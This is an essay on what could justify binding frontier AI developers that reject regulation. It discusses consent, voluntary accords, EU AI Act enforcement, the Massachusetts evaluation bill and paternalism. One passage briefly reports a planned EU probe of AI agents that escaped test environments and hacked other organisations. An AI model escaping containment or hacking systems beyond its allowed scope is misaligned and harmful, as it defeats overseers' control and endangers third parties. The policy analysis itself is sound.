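# Justifying external constraints on frontier AI developers who reject them

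## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a contract or look for security flaws in a computer network, depending on what a user asks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the most often mentioned frontier developers. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to limit how these companies build and release their models, and the companies welcome some of the limits and oppose others. An external constraint is a limit that someone other than the developer sets and enforces. An objecting developer is a frontier developer that rejects a given constraint, whatever its reason. The dispute is over what could justify binding an objecting developer anyway.

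American state laws use revenue to decide which companies they cover. New York first defined them by computing power, then copied California's test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under that test, a "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. Illinois uses the same figure, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). A coalition of startups told Illinois legislators that audits would be an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers, although the audit requirement applies only to companies above the threshold.

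### The limits, from weakest to strongest

The limits differ in how much of the decision to release a model they take out of the developer's hands.

Disclosure demands the least of developers. A developer must publish how it assesses and handles danger, follow what it has published, and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, works this way. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a response to ignorance. They argue that rules made too early may entrench bad policy and rules made too late may leave people exposed, but disclosure at least produces evidence for the next round of rules. California also lets government bodies check companies' claims.

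Outside audits add a reviewer the developer does not control. The auditor may check only whether the company follows its own safety plan, or may examine the model and judge how dangerous it is. The second job is much larger and is the central issue in the Massachusetts dispute.

Liability lets the developer release when it likes but makes it pay afterwards if people are harmed. Some liability already exists. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) cover AI companies as they cover other businesses. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported that a House Democrat floated a draft in October 2026 to make liability suits easier. Liability's place in the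 order is debatable, since a large enough judgment can hurt a company more than any audit. If the harm exceeds what the company owns, liability also cannot cover the rest.

Testing before release with a power to block lets someone other than the developer stop a model's release. This limit has had support within the industry as well as from its critics. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023.

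A ban or a pause goes further, because the developer cannot proceed by passing a test. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the ideas gaining support in both American parties. It also mentions an incoming member of Congress, William Lawrence, who has called for a pause on AI development.

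### Binding rules as of December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was still under revision at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names three states with laws, California, New York and Illinois, and says these centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's is in force. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SoylentNews gives the same date for Illinois. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it against providers of general-purpose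 models since 2 August 2026. The most advanced providers must address dangers such as biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under the legal text on its *Article 93* page, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's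 *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

### The Massachusetts dispute

On 23 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that included rules for frontier AI. The amendment that set the strictest of these rules, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), provides for two checks. A third party audits the developer's compliance with the disclosure rules once a year, and a third party evaluates the models at least once every 120 days. The evaluators form their own view of each type of catastrophic risk, assess how far the models can automate AI research, and state whether they disagree with the developer's published risk report. They get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and they publish a version of their findings within 30 days of delivering them.

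Evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the developer may pay them market rates as long as the result doesn't affect the fee. An evaluator who relies on such fees still has some reason to please the client. The drafters evidently saw this, since they also told the attorney general to look for public or pooled funding.

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that evaluators would look for potential disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion or more in property damage. The state could not use the findings to halt development, so what would be the strictest state safeguards in the country would still amount to an audit rule. Senator Barry Finegold, who steered the bill, spoke of "ensuring catastrophic risk never occurs" in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill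 Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026), but a published evaluation cannot ensure that.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, while OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect against the dangers legislators had in mind. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, likened the annual Illinois audit to a car inspection that covers brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI wrote to legislators asking the state to consider the Illinois approach. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports Google's objection that no testing standards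 exist yet, which would leave both results and compliance uncertain. The trade groups CCIA and SIIA (2026) asked Massachusetts to first study whether a workable system of independent verification exists, as Virginia has chosen to do.

Google's objection has some merit against the text as written. The attorney general would have up to a year to publish standards for who qualifies as an evaluator, but the first evaluations could be due from January 2027, so developers might have to hire evaluators before the standards are published. Those standards would also cover only the evaluators, not the tests. In early September the provision was before a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill. AEI's list of states with frontier laws, published in late October, does not include Massachusetts.

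### Four ways of rejecting a limit

OpenAI and Google both opposed the Massachusetts rule, but "the company objects" can mean several things, and each calls for a different reply.

A developer may deny the danger. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argues that AI will not wipe out humanity on its own and that fear that it might draws attention away from present harms. Frontier developers would find it hard to deny every danger. According to testimony described by Shaw Local, three of them have reported from their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. A company can still accept that a danger is real but hold that it is much smaller than outsiders think.

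A developer may also accept that the danger is real but still reject the rule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for a "lighter touch" in a 2026 interview with Politico, on the grounds that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman already grants that bad things will happen, so more evidence of danger does not answer his argument, and the disagreement is over what harm the benefits can excuse.

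A third developer, OpenAI, accepts the rule but disputes who should apply it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supports independent audits and government testing of the most advanced models. But Lehane argues that federal experts, not states, should conduct highly technical reviews because they have the staff and the access to classified systems.

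Finally, a developer may refuse to be bound unless its rivals are too. In an August 2025 letter quoted by PYMNTS, OpenAI argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from any that burdened their American competitors. On this reasoning, an otherwise good rule is bad if it binds only some competitors.

Three of the four examples come from OpenAI, so a single company can raise several of these objections. Proving the danger beyond doubt would not help a state answer Lehane's objection.

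### Justification, legitimacy and authority

The justification of a constraint is the set of reasons that make it right to impose. Legitimacy is an enforcer's moral permission to impose and enforce a rule. Authority is the power to create a duty to obey by issuing a rule. The three often occur together, and people conflate them in ordinary conversation.

A speed limit of 20 miles an hour outside a school has a justification if it would save children from injury. If a resident paints a "20" sign and demands £50 from each driver who ignores it, the reasons for the limit are as good as before, but the resident lacks legitimacy, meaning permission to enforce it by collecting fines. Most people would say the resident may step into the road to make a speeding driver brake before the crossing. But that permission doesn't give the resident authority, meaning the power to create duties for others,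 so drivers have no new duty if the resident tells them to keep to 15 from now on. The town council does have this authority. Before it acts, a careful driver might reasonably choose 18 or 22, but once it sets the limit at 20, drivers have a duty to keep to 20 because the council has settled the matter. If the council sets the same limit on an empty bypass to raise money from fines, that rule lacks a justification, though the council may keep its general standing to make traffic rules.

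The four objections concern different questions. Denying the danger or rejecting the rule challenges the justification. Lehane's argument is about whether a state should be the one to do the testing, not whether testing is justified. The objection about rivals is harder to classify. It could mean that a one-sided rule does no good, which concerns justification, or that it is unfair to the company it binds, which some would also count against the enforcer's legitimacy.

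### The release example

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model. Outside evaluators put the chance that the release leads to mass harm at 1 in 1,000 and ask the developer to wait. The developer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000 and refuses.

The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. If mass harm means 50 people dead or seriously injured, the smallest event that would count in Massachusetts, the expected toll is 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 people on the evaluators' figure and 0.00005 on the developer's. For an event that killed a million people, the expected tolls would be 1,000 deaths and 1 death. If a hundred releases each carried an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, compared with about 1 in 10,000 on the developer's figure.

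Past experience cannot show who is right. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that incidents disclosed so far have caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. That record is consistent with both estimates. It would take roughly 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster for the record alone to be strong evidence against the estimate of 1 in 1,000. Both estimates in the example are therefore judgments, and the evaluators' is not necessarily the better one.

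### Three kinds of ground, and a test

The possible grounds for making this developer wait fall into three kinds, sorted by whether they still hold when the developer refuses.

Consent is a natural starting point because a company that has agreed to a limit has little ground to object to it. Actual consent is agreement that someone gave, tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, and hypothetical consent is agreement that someone would give under stated conditions. If the developer never agreed and now refuses, there is no actual consent, and anyone who relies on consent has to find it in the developer's conduct or in what the developer would say if better informed. An earlier promise makes the case harder, and this is a current question because several frontier developers signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026.

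A different kind of justification appeals to the developer's own good. Interfering with someone against their will for their own good is paternalism, so the developer's refusal does not by itself defeat this justification. A disaster might ruin the developer, which is a reason to prevent it for the developer's sake. But that reason doesn't cover the harm to most of the people in the evaluators' estimate, who neither work for the developer nor own shares in it.

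External standards bind a party whether or not it accepts them. A driver who sincerely denies that pedestrians have any right to safety must still brake for them. In the release example, such a standard might come from the rights of the people the release would endanger, from a duty to obey a common rule even when one disagrees with it, or from the public's claim to a say over private power on this scale. None of these depends on the developer's agreement, so they are the obvious candidates for binding a developer who objects. But anyone who invokes one still has to show that the standard holds, that it supports waiting at odds of 1 in 1,000 when those odds are disputed, and that the body giving the order is entitled to give it.

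## Consent: developers are bound by what they have agreed to

Defenders of a constraint have much less to prove if the developer has agreed to it. Suppose the developer in the release example promised a year ago to hold back any model that outside evaluators gave more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing mass harm. The evaluators now put the chance at 1 in 1,000, so the developer is obliged to delay the release. Nobody has to prove that the evaluators' estimate is better than the developer's 1 in 1,000,000, or claim authority over the developer, because the developer itself chose the evaluators' estimate as the test.

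The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955) that a promise gives its recipient a right to the promised act, and that this right comes from the transaction between the two parties, whatever the merits of the act. A promise can therefore bind a developer that later objects to it. No one could rely on a promise that lapsed whenever the company changed its mind.

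Relying on developers' own commitments also has practical attractions. Developers know their own models better than any legislature does. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump made this point, saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Companies can also change a promise faster than a parliament can amend a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the same occasion that technological advances had helped make an earlier House AI task force's legislative ideas obsolete.

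### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The main American example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the six leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

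They reached an agreement quickly. Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted the text, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

Each company undertook to put four layers of control in place, which the Indian news agency ANI quotes at length:

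- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

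Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is accurate because a promise can bind morally even if no court would enforce it. But whoever receives a promise can release the other side from it, so it matters who received this one. If the companies made their promise to the president, he can release them. The promise seems to have been made to a wider audience, because the signatories wrote that the controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If so, no official can waive the promise on the public's behalf, though it is also unclear who could complain of a breach.

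The accord's terms are modest, and none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. In the release example, a developer could hire the evaluators, receive their estimate of 1 in 1,000, show its board committee that the controls work as designed, and release the model. The accord would be an obstacle only if the committee treated the estimate itself as a problem to fix. AP also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

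The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. For the board committee, the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

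### Who could punish a broken promise

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed it, argues that the promise can still be enforced because the companies made it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a company that advertised an audit it never held. Cato counts this in favour of the accord, because companies can choose their own auditors without a government licensing scheme, while the government can still act against those that break their promise.

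Lawyers made the same argument about an earlier set of pledges, which seven AI companies gave the White House in 2023. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* points out that some of those pledges, such as the promise to test models internally and externally, were specific enough to act on immediately, and that the states have nearly the same powers as the FTC. The FTC has warned AI companies that they must honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", in a statement quoted by MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. That warning concerned customer data, and the agency cited as precedents its cases against two health companies, GoodRx and BetterHelp, which it accused of sharing data they had promised to keep confidential.

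Deception is harder to prove when the promise is a safety pledge. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, notes that a deception case ordinarily needs a material claim, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It is much harder to tell when a company's controls have stopped being "robust" than when it has shared data it promised to keep private, and Cato concedes that nobody knows which agency or document would decide. It is also unclear whether the FTC would bring a case. Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

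Even a willing FTC could punish a company only for failing to do what it said it would. A company can avoid this by doing more or by announcing a lower standard in advance, which deceives nobody. The rule against deception is also an external standard, because the FTC can apply it without a company's agreement. Under Cato's enforcement argument, then, a company's consent determines what it must do, but ordinary law makes that duty enforceable.

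### Conditions in government contracts

Contracts avoid much of this vagueness. A government that buys AI services can write a limit into the contract, such as a ban on deploying a model before an agency has tested it, and withhold payment if the company doesn't comply. A developer that dislikes the condition can turn down the contract. An executive order of July 2025 took this approach to political bias rather than safety. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and left companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

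The justification holds as long as a developer that refuses loses only the contract. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats on the grounds that refusing an offer leaves you roughly where you would have been without it, while refusing a threat leaves you worse off. Agreement under a threat counts for much less.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 came close to that line, although in this case the developer wanted the limits. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department could have taken its business elsewhere, but it went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which pressured other defence contractors to drop the company too. Cato cites the episode as a warning about what an executive can do when its power has no defined limits. If a government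 can respond to a refusal this way, a contract condition no longer rests on consent alone. Milder pressure may have the same effect in a market where the government is a very large customer.

The accord raises a similar question about whether the companies signed freely. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of new models before release and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Yet ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in the same month the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Companies that signed the accord in September therefore knew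 what the government could do without a statute. Still, on the day they signed, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, so the evidence that anyone forced them is thin. Their signatures probably do bind them, but are weaker evidence of what they would have chosen without any pressure.

### Promises that developers have revised

Developers began publishing their own safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, tied each level of model capability to a set of safety measures. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. This is close to the promise imagined at the start of this section, except that Anthropic would do the measuring. The most important change to the policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed the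 unilateral commitment to pause. The revised policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest measures to the second category. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in *Time* magazine, arguing that stopping while its competitors carried on would help nobody.

Its rivals had already adopted policies that allowed for the same reasoning. In its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment,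 and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind likewise warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

ARI says that each of the three companies has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over two years. ARI is arguing for a law, and its summary leaves out the case for revising those commitments. The first frameworks set thresholds for models that did not exist yet, and some of those thresholds were bound to be wrong. Companies that weaken their written commitments also don't always act recklessly. AP reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord was signed, and nobody outside the company had ordered it to.

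The revisions do show that these frameworks are closer to published statements of intent than to ordinary promises. Only the person who received a promise can cancel it, but a company may rewrite its own framework. The quick adaptation that supporters of voluntary commitments praise depends on this same power to rewrite. California's law requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but it leaves that power in place. A large developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and from then on the law holds it to the new version.

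In the release example, exceptions for competitors weaken the commitment most. A developer that promised to wait unless a rival released a similar model is free to go ahead as soon as one does. Commercial pressure to release is greatest at that point, and the rival's dangerous model does not make the developer's own any less dangerous.

### Europe's voluntary code and the companies outside it

No set of promises covers every important developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A laboratory that does not exist yet, a case Cato raises, could reach the frontier next year and ignore the accord without breaking a promise. Courts might in time treat the accord as the standard of care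 for the whole industry, as Cato suggests, but the newcomer's duty would then come from the courts and not from anything it had agreed to.

The European Union has combined a voluntary code of practice with the AI Act, which applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. The code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a ready-made way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Eight days later, Meta declined to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

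*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, still did not list Meta as a signatory in September 2026. It did list Amazon and Microsoft, which stayed out of the American accord, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted one set of commitments while his company refused another, which suggests that developers consent most readily to terms they wrote themselves.

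Refusing to sign the code changed how Meta must prove its compliance, but not its legal duties. The European Commission focuses on checking that signatories follow the code. According to its *General FAQ* (2025), companies that haven't signed must report the measures they have taken and explain why these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code item by item. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do. This reason is fair, since a regulator needs to ask more questions of a company that follows its own method, although a critic could call the extra scrutiny a penalty for withholding consent. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they too must then prove compliance another way.

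The AI Office has now begun to use its powers on both groups. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler reads them as a sign that the Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters by other means. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks on compliance. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that the requests are not in themselves findings that anyone broke the law. The same article adds that models already on the market before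 August 2025 have longer to comply, so an old model and a new one from the same company can face different demands.

By December, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code. Signing gave them an easier way to show compliance but did not make them immune from enforcement. Meta did not sign, so something other than a signature must justify applying the Act to it, and the same justification must cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

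### Does doing business in a country count as agreeing to its rules?

Someone might reply that Meta consented to the Act by selling in Europe. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, even if they only travel on its roads. David Hume answered in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor artisan with no foreign language and no savings has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he does not jump into the sea.

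Hume's answer has much less force for frontier developers, which choose their markets and sometimes stay out of them. In 2024 Meta withheld a new family of models from the European Union, saying that its regulators were unpredictable. A company that can leave a market of some 450 million people but stays for the revenue looks more like a willing participant than like Hume's sleeper. Leaving the country where its staff and data centres are would be much harder, so the argument from consent is weaker for American law applied to American companies.

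A deeper problem with tacit consent is that conduct amounts to agreement only where the other party already has the right to set the conditions. Suppose a neighbour announces that by staying in your house after noon you agree to pay him £10. If you stay, you owe him nothing, because he had no right to attach that meaning to your staying. If you order at a restaurant that posts its prices at the door, you do owe the bill, because the owner is entitled to set the terms. To argue that Meta consented by operating in Europe, one must first show that the Union may set conditions for operating there. Once that is shown, Meta's consent adds little to the argument.

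Tacit consent is also too limited geographically for this danger. It binds a developer only where it does business, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen may harm people in countries where the developer has never sold anything.

### Fair play: taking the benefits of other people's restraint

Hart suggested another route in the same 1955 essay, and John Rawls later developed it as the duty of fair play. When people run a joint scheme by accepting limits on their freedom, those who benefit from their restraint owe them the same restraint in return. This duty resembles consent because, although it requires no agreement, it depends on something the developer did, which is taking the benefits.

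If five developers delay their models for testing and a sixth does not, the sixth gains customers while the others wait. It also gains if the testing makes the public more willing to trust AI products. Its rivals could fairly complain that it benefits from their testing without accepting the same delay. In the case of the accord, Microsoft and Amazon may benefit in this way from audits that other companies pay for.

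Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day each. You have enjoyed listening from your window now and then. Most people think you need not give up a day when your turn comes, since you never asked for the entertainment and could not easily avoid it. A. John Simmons drew the lesson in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that people must knowingly and willingly accept a benefit, not merely receive it, to be obligated in return. George Klosko replied in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that some goods, such as physical security, are so necessary to everyone that we may presume people want them, and that receiving these goods is enough to create an obligation.

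Klosko's reply helps against some objecting developers. Protection from a catastrophe is the kind of good Klosko has in mind, and the developer's own staff want it as much as anyone does. But the developer in the release example thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller than the evaluators do. From its point of view, the others are accepting heavy burdens for almost no benefit and expecting it to share them. Insisting that the benefit is large brings back the disputed estimate, which the appeal to consent had seemed to let us avoid.

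Fair play also depends on others doing their part. If only two of six developers delay their models, there is hardly a scheme for the other four to exploit. OpenAI's complaint about Chinese competitors relies on this condition. It has some weight as an argument about fairness but much less as an argument about the people at risk, because their interest in not being harmed is no weaker when a second company also endangers them.

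### Would a better-informed developer agree?

A developer hypothetically consents to a limit, even one it has rejected, if it would accept that limit when better informed, or when it did not know whether it would be the company or one of the people at risk. Rawls made this kind of thought experiment famous as a test of whether social arrangements are just.

In "The Original Position", a 1973 essay on Rawls, Ronald Dworkin stated the standard objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you did not know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is a masterpiece. The fact that you would have said yes on Monday does not entitle anyone to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. If there are good reasons to make you sell, the imagined sale adds nothing to them.

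The release example raises a further difficulty, because we have to decide what a well-informed version of the developer would believe before we can say whether it would agree to wait. It may well agree if we give it the evaluators' estimate, but it refuses if we give it the real developer's. The method cannot settle the dispute, because somebody has to decide which estimate is right before using it.

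David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent in "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017). Suppose two unconscious patients have the same injury and need blood. One would accept a transfusion, and the other is a committed Jehovah's Witness who would refuse. Most of us think the doctor should treat them differently, even though the medical benefit is the same. Each patient's hypothetical answer seems to matter in its own right, and Dworkin's objection does not explain this.

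Enoch explains this by arguing that we value autonomy for two separate reasons. One is sovereignty, which means that some decisions are yours to make and others should leave them to you even when you choose badly. The other is non-alienation, which means that it is good for your life to fit your deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot satisfy sovereignty, because you never actually made the decision. It can matter for non-alienation, because it is evidence of what fits your commitments. Even though the second patient cannot make decisions, the transfusion would put something into their life that they deeply reject.

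An objecting developer is not unconscious. It can speak and it has said no, so if the release is the developer's own decision to make, Enoch's account gives no licence to replace the refusal with an imagined yes. Non-alienation may still count for something. OpenAI's charter of 2018 declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and a limit that serves that aim is less foreign to the company than its current managers may feel. But this helps only with companies that have professed such aims, and it is doubtful that a corporation has a life from which it could be alienated. At most, the fit between a limit and a company's charter weakens one complaint the company might make. It does not give anyone permission to impose the limit. (David Estlund's normative consent, on which a wrongful refusal has no effect, is a different idea and belongs with theories of authority.)

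Conditional agreement should be treated separately. A developer that says "we will pause if our rivals do" has actually agreed to something, and it is obliged to pause once its rivals do. Why a company might want a government to get its rivals to pause is a question about developers who ask to be bound.

Consent can therefore justify holding the six signatories to their audits, a contractor to its contract, and a company to its own stopping rule for as long as it has no right to withdraw the rule. In each case the company is bound only by the terms it accepted, and the people a release would endanger had no say in those terms. If the developer in the release example promised an audit, it must hold the audit. But releasing the model against the evaluators' advice would not break that promise, so stopping the release would need a justification other than consent.

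## Paternalism: limits for the developers' or users' own good

A government could hold back an unwilling developer for the developer's own sake, much as many governments make motorcyclists wear helmets. Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin who objected to hypothetical contracts) defines paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). Someone acts paternalistically towards you if three things are true:

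- They interfere with your liberty or autonomy.
- They do so without your consent.
- They do so only because they believe it will improve your welfare, or otherwise promote your interests, values or good.

Few real AI rules fit this definition. The Massachusetts senators, for example, were concerned about the victims of a disaster, not about OpenAI. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong, since a legislature often acts for several reasons at once. But the word is useful here because it isolates the question of whether concern for the developer's own good could justify a limit by itself.

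In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people in order to prevent harm to others, but that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason. Gerald Dworkin's 1971 essay *Paternalism* identifies two arguments behind this view. The first is that people know their own circumstances far better than officials do, and care about them more, so officials who interfere will probably do it "wrongly and in the wrong place". Dworkin answers that this creates a presumption against interference but not a ban, because people sometimes misjudge their interests. The second is that an adult's way of living is best because it is that adult's own, even if a wiser one was available, and that anyone who coerces adults for their own good denies that they are independent agents. Dworkin thinks this argument is stronger, though it too leaves room for some paternalism. Mill himself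 would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their power to choose.

### The case for protecting developers from themselves

Developers would not escape a catastrophe that their own models caused. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the industry was gambling with our lives, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Developers also work under commercial pressure. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told the New York Times that some people in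 the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

Such pressure can distort judgment. A company whose future depends on a model has a strong motive to believe that the chance of disaster is one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

How far a paternalist may go depends on the type of mistake. Weak paternalists interfere when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, but they don't interfere with the ends themselves. If the developer wants to survive and misjudges the odds, a weak paternalist may make it wait. Soft paternalists interfere only to find out whether someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a man who cannot understand our warnings is about to step onto a damaged bridge. We may hold him back until we know that he understands the danger, but if he still wants to cross then, the soft paternalist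 lets him go. In the release example, soft paternalism would justify making the developer read the evaluators' report and perhaps reply to it, but nothing more. Weak paternalism would justify a longer wait, but only if the evaluators' estimate is correct, which the developer disputes.

Even if the evaluators are right, the developer's own good is a tiny part of what is at stake. Suppose it employs 5,000 people and a disaster kills a million of the world's 8 billion people at random. The expected number of its employees among the dead is 5,000 × 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000, or about 0.6.

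### Does a company have a good of its own?

Dworkin's definition also requires someone whose good the interference promotes, and a company may not qualify. Although a company can lose money, it cannot suffer, and "its interests" may be shorthand for those of its executives, staff and shareholders.

Mill's objection to paternalism is weaker when the developer is a corporation. A corporation has no life of its own to plan, so the argument that choosing for oneself is valuable hardly applies to it. The argument that people know their own interests best still has some force, since managers usually understand their business better than officials do.

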